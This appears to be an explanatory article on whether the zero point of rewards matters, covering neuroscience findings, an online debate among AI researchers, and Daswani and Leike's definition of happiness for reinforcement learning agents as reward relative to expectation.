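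Gains and losses also interact when they occur together. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (2026) found that punishments in the same context increased the effect of rewards on behaviour and brain activity. It also cites animal experiments in which punishments altered reward-seeking and the activity of dopamine neurons. Punishments could increase the effect of rewards by lowering the reference point, so that any reward exceeds it by more. But the paper also cites evidence that people learn about rewards and punishments separately and combine them only when making a choice.

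### Positive and negative motivation

AI researchers have debated whether these findings reflect a real difference between positive and negative motivation or only where zero is set. In an online discussion, Richard Ngo argued that the distinction means little if goals are reward or utility functions, because it depends on how one normalises them. But on some theories of the brain, goals are parts of the agent's world model that represent how things should or shouldn't be. Ngo thought the distinction was sharp in that case, because the agent tries to bring about some of the states it represents and avoid others.

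A participant called leogao replied that an agent drawn towards everything can still learn to do what draws it most, but its updates are noisier, which is the reason for using a baseline. leogao hypothesized that people have a built-in baseline that reduces this noise, set near the average reward in the environment where humans evolved. Rewards above the baseline would feel good and rewards below it would feel bad. The baseline would adjust to new circumstances, but imperfectly. Mild depression and mild mania might then be baselines that are slightly off in opposite directions, and either error would slow learning a little.

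Steven Byrnes considered the difference much deeper, with "good" and "bad" leading to different kinds of behaviour, not just to more or less of the same kind. His example is *run-and-tumble* movement, in which a simple organism keeps going while things are going well and turns in a random direction when they are going badly. Byrnes suggests that the human sense of good and bad descends from such a signal in a worm-like ancestor. A person stands up if the thought of doing so is appealing; otherwise, another thought replaces it more or less at random.

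Byrnes's position is closer to leogao's than it looks, because both depend on the sign of a difference. Byrnes describes the threshold for tumbling as an estimate of how well a random new plan would turn out. If an organism is getting 2 and expects 3 from a new direction, it should turn, and adding 10 to both numbers doesn't change that. The experiments with symbols suggest that people can move the zero point within a single session, so it can't be entirely built in.

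The disagreement is about whether results for ideal learners apply to actual ones. A sceptic replied to leogao that an agent in a very large world experiences only a tiny part of it and has to generalise to the rest. The agent can't try everything and let the errors average out, so a badly placed zero might ruin its learning instead of just slowing it down.

Alex Turner made a related point in a separate exchange. The zero point doesn't affect which policy is best, but the policy a learner ends up with depends on the order in which rewards arrived. Rewarding one child for drinking juice may strengthen a general tendency to approach juice, while punishing another for choosing the alternatives would weaken other tendencies and might leave that one unchanged. The two children could then behave differently in situations that neither has met before. Zhu and colleagues' work on language models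 is consistent with this, since training only on correct answers and training only on wrong ones produced different models. Turner's point holds without a special zero in the world, as long as the learner's early updates affect its later ones.

Another participant argued that a single attracting beacon is enough to make someone stop at one exact spot in an open field, whereas repelling beacons would have to surround the spot. This difference seems to come from the number of places marked rather than the sign of the reward. A reward of 0 at the spot and −1 everywhere else guides a person as well as 1 at the spot and 0 everywhere else, provided they can't end the exercise early.

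### Whether a negative reward is bad for the recipient

None of this settles whether receiving −1 is unpleasant. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that the reward itself can't measure an agent's happiness. Adding a constant to every reward would make the agent happier or unhappier by any amount we like, although the agent would face essentially the same problem. They propose to measure happiness relative to expectation:

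happiness = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where V is the agent's own estimate of the value. This is the error that many learning programs use to update their estimates, and the activity of dopamine in parts of the mammalian brain is closely related to it.

The formula counts news about the future as well as the present reward. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before an announcement that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive reward, but the announcement lowers her expectations by far more, so she is unhappy overall. A passenger who had been sure all along that the plane would crash would be happy about the drink.

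A shift in rewards has no lasting effect on happiness in this sense. The robot that waits at its depot for 1.2 per step, with γ = 0.9, values its situation at 12, so its happiness is 1.2 + 10.8 − 12 = 0. If the designer subtracts 5 from every reward, its happiness first falls to −3.8 + 10.8 − 12 = −5. Once the robot has learned the new value of −38, its happiness returns to −3.8 − 34.2 + 38 = 0. Scaling the rewards changes the size of the happiness but not its sign.

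Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent with correct estimates has an expected happiness of zero, whatever its rewards. They compare this to the finding that people often return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident. But their result also means that an agent in permanent, fully expected pain would not be unhappy. Anyone who thinks such an agent is badly off has to believe that something other than its choices and expectations sets a zero point for the scale. Daswani and Leike loosely equate reward with pleasure, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because adding a constant to every reward changes the amount of pleasure just as arbitrarily.

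The definition has other odd results. An agent that always expects less than the worst possible future would be happy at every step, though Daswani and Leike note that it wouldn't act sensibly. A Q-learner that knows the optimal values but still takes occasional random actions has an expected happiness of zero or less, because those values assume it always takes the best action. Another program that took the same actions but estimated the value of its actual behavior would have an expected happiness of zero. This difference in how they estimate value seems unlikely to make one of them worse off.

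This definition of happiness also can't be used to compare agents, because doubling one agent's rewards doubles its happiness. Daswani and Leike accept this and point out that utilities have the same limitation. They add that the definition doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others.

Daswani and Leike tested the idea on data from a smartphone game in which over 18,000 people chose between sure amounts and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a sum of past rewards that gave less weight to older ones. They call the test inconclusive because the average expected reward in the game was close to 0, which made reward nearly the same as reward relative to expectation. A better test would use a game in which people come to expect large gains or large losses.

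Even a perfect match with people's ratings would not show whether a machine consciously experiences anything. Daswani and Leike explicitly set that question aside, and a program can calculate the same error whether or not it is conscious.
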